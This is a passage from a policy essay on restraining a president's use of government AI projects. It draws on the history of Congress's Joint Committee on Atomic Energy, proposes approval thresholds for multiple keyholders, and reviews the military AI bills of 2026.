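| Outside audits | Contract for a lab; statute for a government project | Yes, if only a contract or an order requires them |
| Expiry dates | Statute | No |
| AI tools for Congress and the courts | Money for each branch | No, but the president could put pressure on suppliers |

Forethought considers contracts especially promising because they are easier to get than laws and could give both the company and the government a veto. That April 2025 advice looks weaker after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A company can insist on a veto only if the government can't easily punish it or switch to a competitor. A statute requiring every agency to accept the same contract terms would be much safer, since no lab would have to fight for them alone.

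### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress tried something similar in 1946, when it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, to oversee the civilian commission that ran the nuclear programme. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the joint committee's powers in detail. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a duty that Congress extended to the Defense Department in 1954. The committee averaged about 20 staff at a time when most committees could have only four professionals and six clerks.

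The joint committee's right to information made a difference. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years but reportedly didn't know how many nuclear weapons the military had, or where they were, until he joined the joint committee in 1971. The joint committee's 1960 visit to NATO bases also helped bring about code locks on nuclear weapons.

The joint committee had power over the programme as well as information about it. Nearly all atomic legislation went through it. At first the commission had permanent legal authority for its work, but from 1954 it needed a new law for each construction project, and by 1963 for all its activities. This requirement worked much like an expiry date on the commission's authority. Some decisions also had to be put before the committee for a set period before taking effect, such as 30 days for sharing atomic secrets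 with another country, which gave Congress a chance to block them without the president's signature. Since the Supreme Court ruled against such vetoes in 1983, Congress can still make an agency report a decision and wait, but it must pass a law to block it.

A clear statutory right to information didn't guarantee that the committee would get it. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission from 1953 to 1958 and also advised President Eisenhower, withheld some information on the ground that his advice to the president was confidential. The committee got its way partly through the Senate's power to confirm appointees. Strauss declined another term, and his successor was confirmed only after giving assurances about how he would run the commission. Congress would not have that leverage over a White House aide who ran an AI project.

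The committee's main failing was that it wanted the programme to grow. Its members believed in nuclear power, pushed for the hydrogen bomb and used legislation to start projects that the executive opposed. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had so much influence within the committee that Symington was shocked. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Few other members of Congress knew enough to challenge it, because it guarded secrets that no other committee could see.

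The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977) abolished the joint committee and transferred its right to information to the ordinary committees responsible for each subject. This left Congress with no single body that could see the whole programme. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 2001 suggested reviving the model for intelligence, but Congress did not do so. A senior Senate aide quoted in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) said the atomic committee "wasn't really that effective", whereas a 1961 study had called it probably the most powerful committee in American history. They can both be right, because the committee was very good at expanding the programme but much less interested in restraining it.

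A joint committee on AI would need the same access and staff as the atomic committee. But its members should serve limited terms, which the atomic committee's members did not, and at least one other committee should receive the same information in case the joint committee began promoting the project it oversees.

### Would a determined president remove the rules?

The presidents who most need restraint are also the most likely to remove it. Forethought acknowledges this risk and gives three replies. Some safeguards, such as limits that a lab enforces technically, cannot be removed by any one person. Others are harder to drop if they impose little burden and people understand the reasons for them. And a leader who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never seriously consider it.

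The first reply is weaker now that agencies have instructions to prevent labs from enforcing such limits. The mass dismissal of inspectors general in January 2025 counts against the second, because a president ignored a well-known notice rule and faced almost no consequences. The third is plausible but hard to test.

A better answer is to attach an immediate penalty to removing a safeguard. For example, a law could suspend the project's funding for computing whenever a keyholder's seat was empty. A president who dismissed a keyholder would then have to persuade the Senate to confirm a replacement before the project could continue. But this wouldn't work if a company was paying for the computers.

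Harris and Harris argue that the checks must exist before anyone needs them, because a small group could otherwise corrupt the whole project. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support strong protections if they don't know who will hold power later. American politicians are partly in that position, since Trump can't run again and neither party knows who will win in 2028. A law that took effect in January 2029 might therefore be easier to pass, although much of the project could already exist by then.

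### Would divided control slow the country's defence?

Harris and Harris, who want strong oversight, concede that checks take time and that telling more people about a decision makes leaks more likely. Forethought also admits in its policy list that the rules it proposes could slow the government's adoption of AI, and it favours safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

Some decisions, such as how to respond to incoming missiles, are too urgent to wait for four keyholders. But the uses that would most help a president against Congress are rarely that urgent. A search of Americans' messages can usually wait a few hours, and retraining a model to remove its refusals can wait for days. Harris and Harris suggest deciding in advance which narrow set of decisions operators may make immediately and which must go to someone more democratically accountable. An emergency use outside that set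 could start with one approval and stop after 72 hours unless four keyholders confirmed it.

The illustration also suggests that the threshold matters more than the number of keyholders. Requiring four approvals out of five would block about 2% of proper requests, but requiring all five would block 23%.

### What Congress had adopted by late 2026

Congress had adopted very little of this. According to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a Pentagon committee that monitors progress towards artificial general intelligence to report to the congressional defence committees by the beginning of 2027. The report should tell Congress something about AI progress, but the requirement gives nobody outside the Pentagon a say in how the military uses AI.

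Senators proposed more rules in 2026. Adam Schiff's bill would require detailed records of how the military chose its targets and would protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons (the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026)). Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares these and other bills, finds that nearly all require some form of human control but none fully defines it. The bills mostly leave that control with commanders and operators, who answer to the president, so more people could refuse an order, but no approval would be required from anyone independent of the president.

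Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, so a president could no longer abolish it by changing a directive. The House draft did not strengthen human oversight, according to ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

Disputes about other subjects then held up the bill. Senate Democrats blocked it in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on military technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel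 tech measure from defense bill*).
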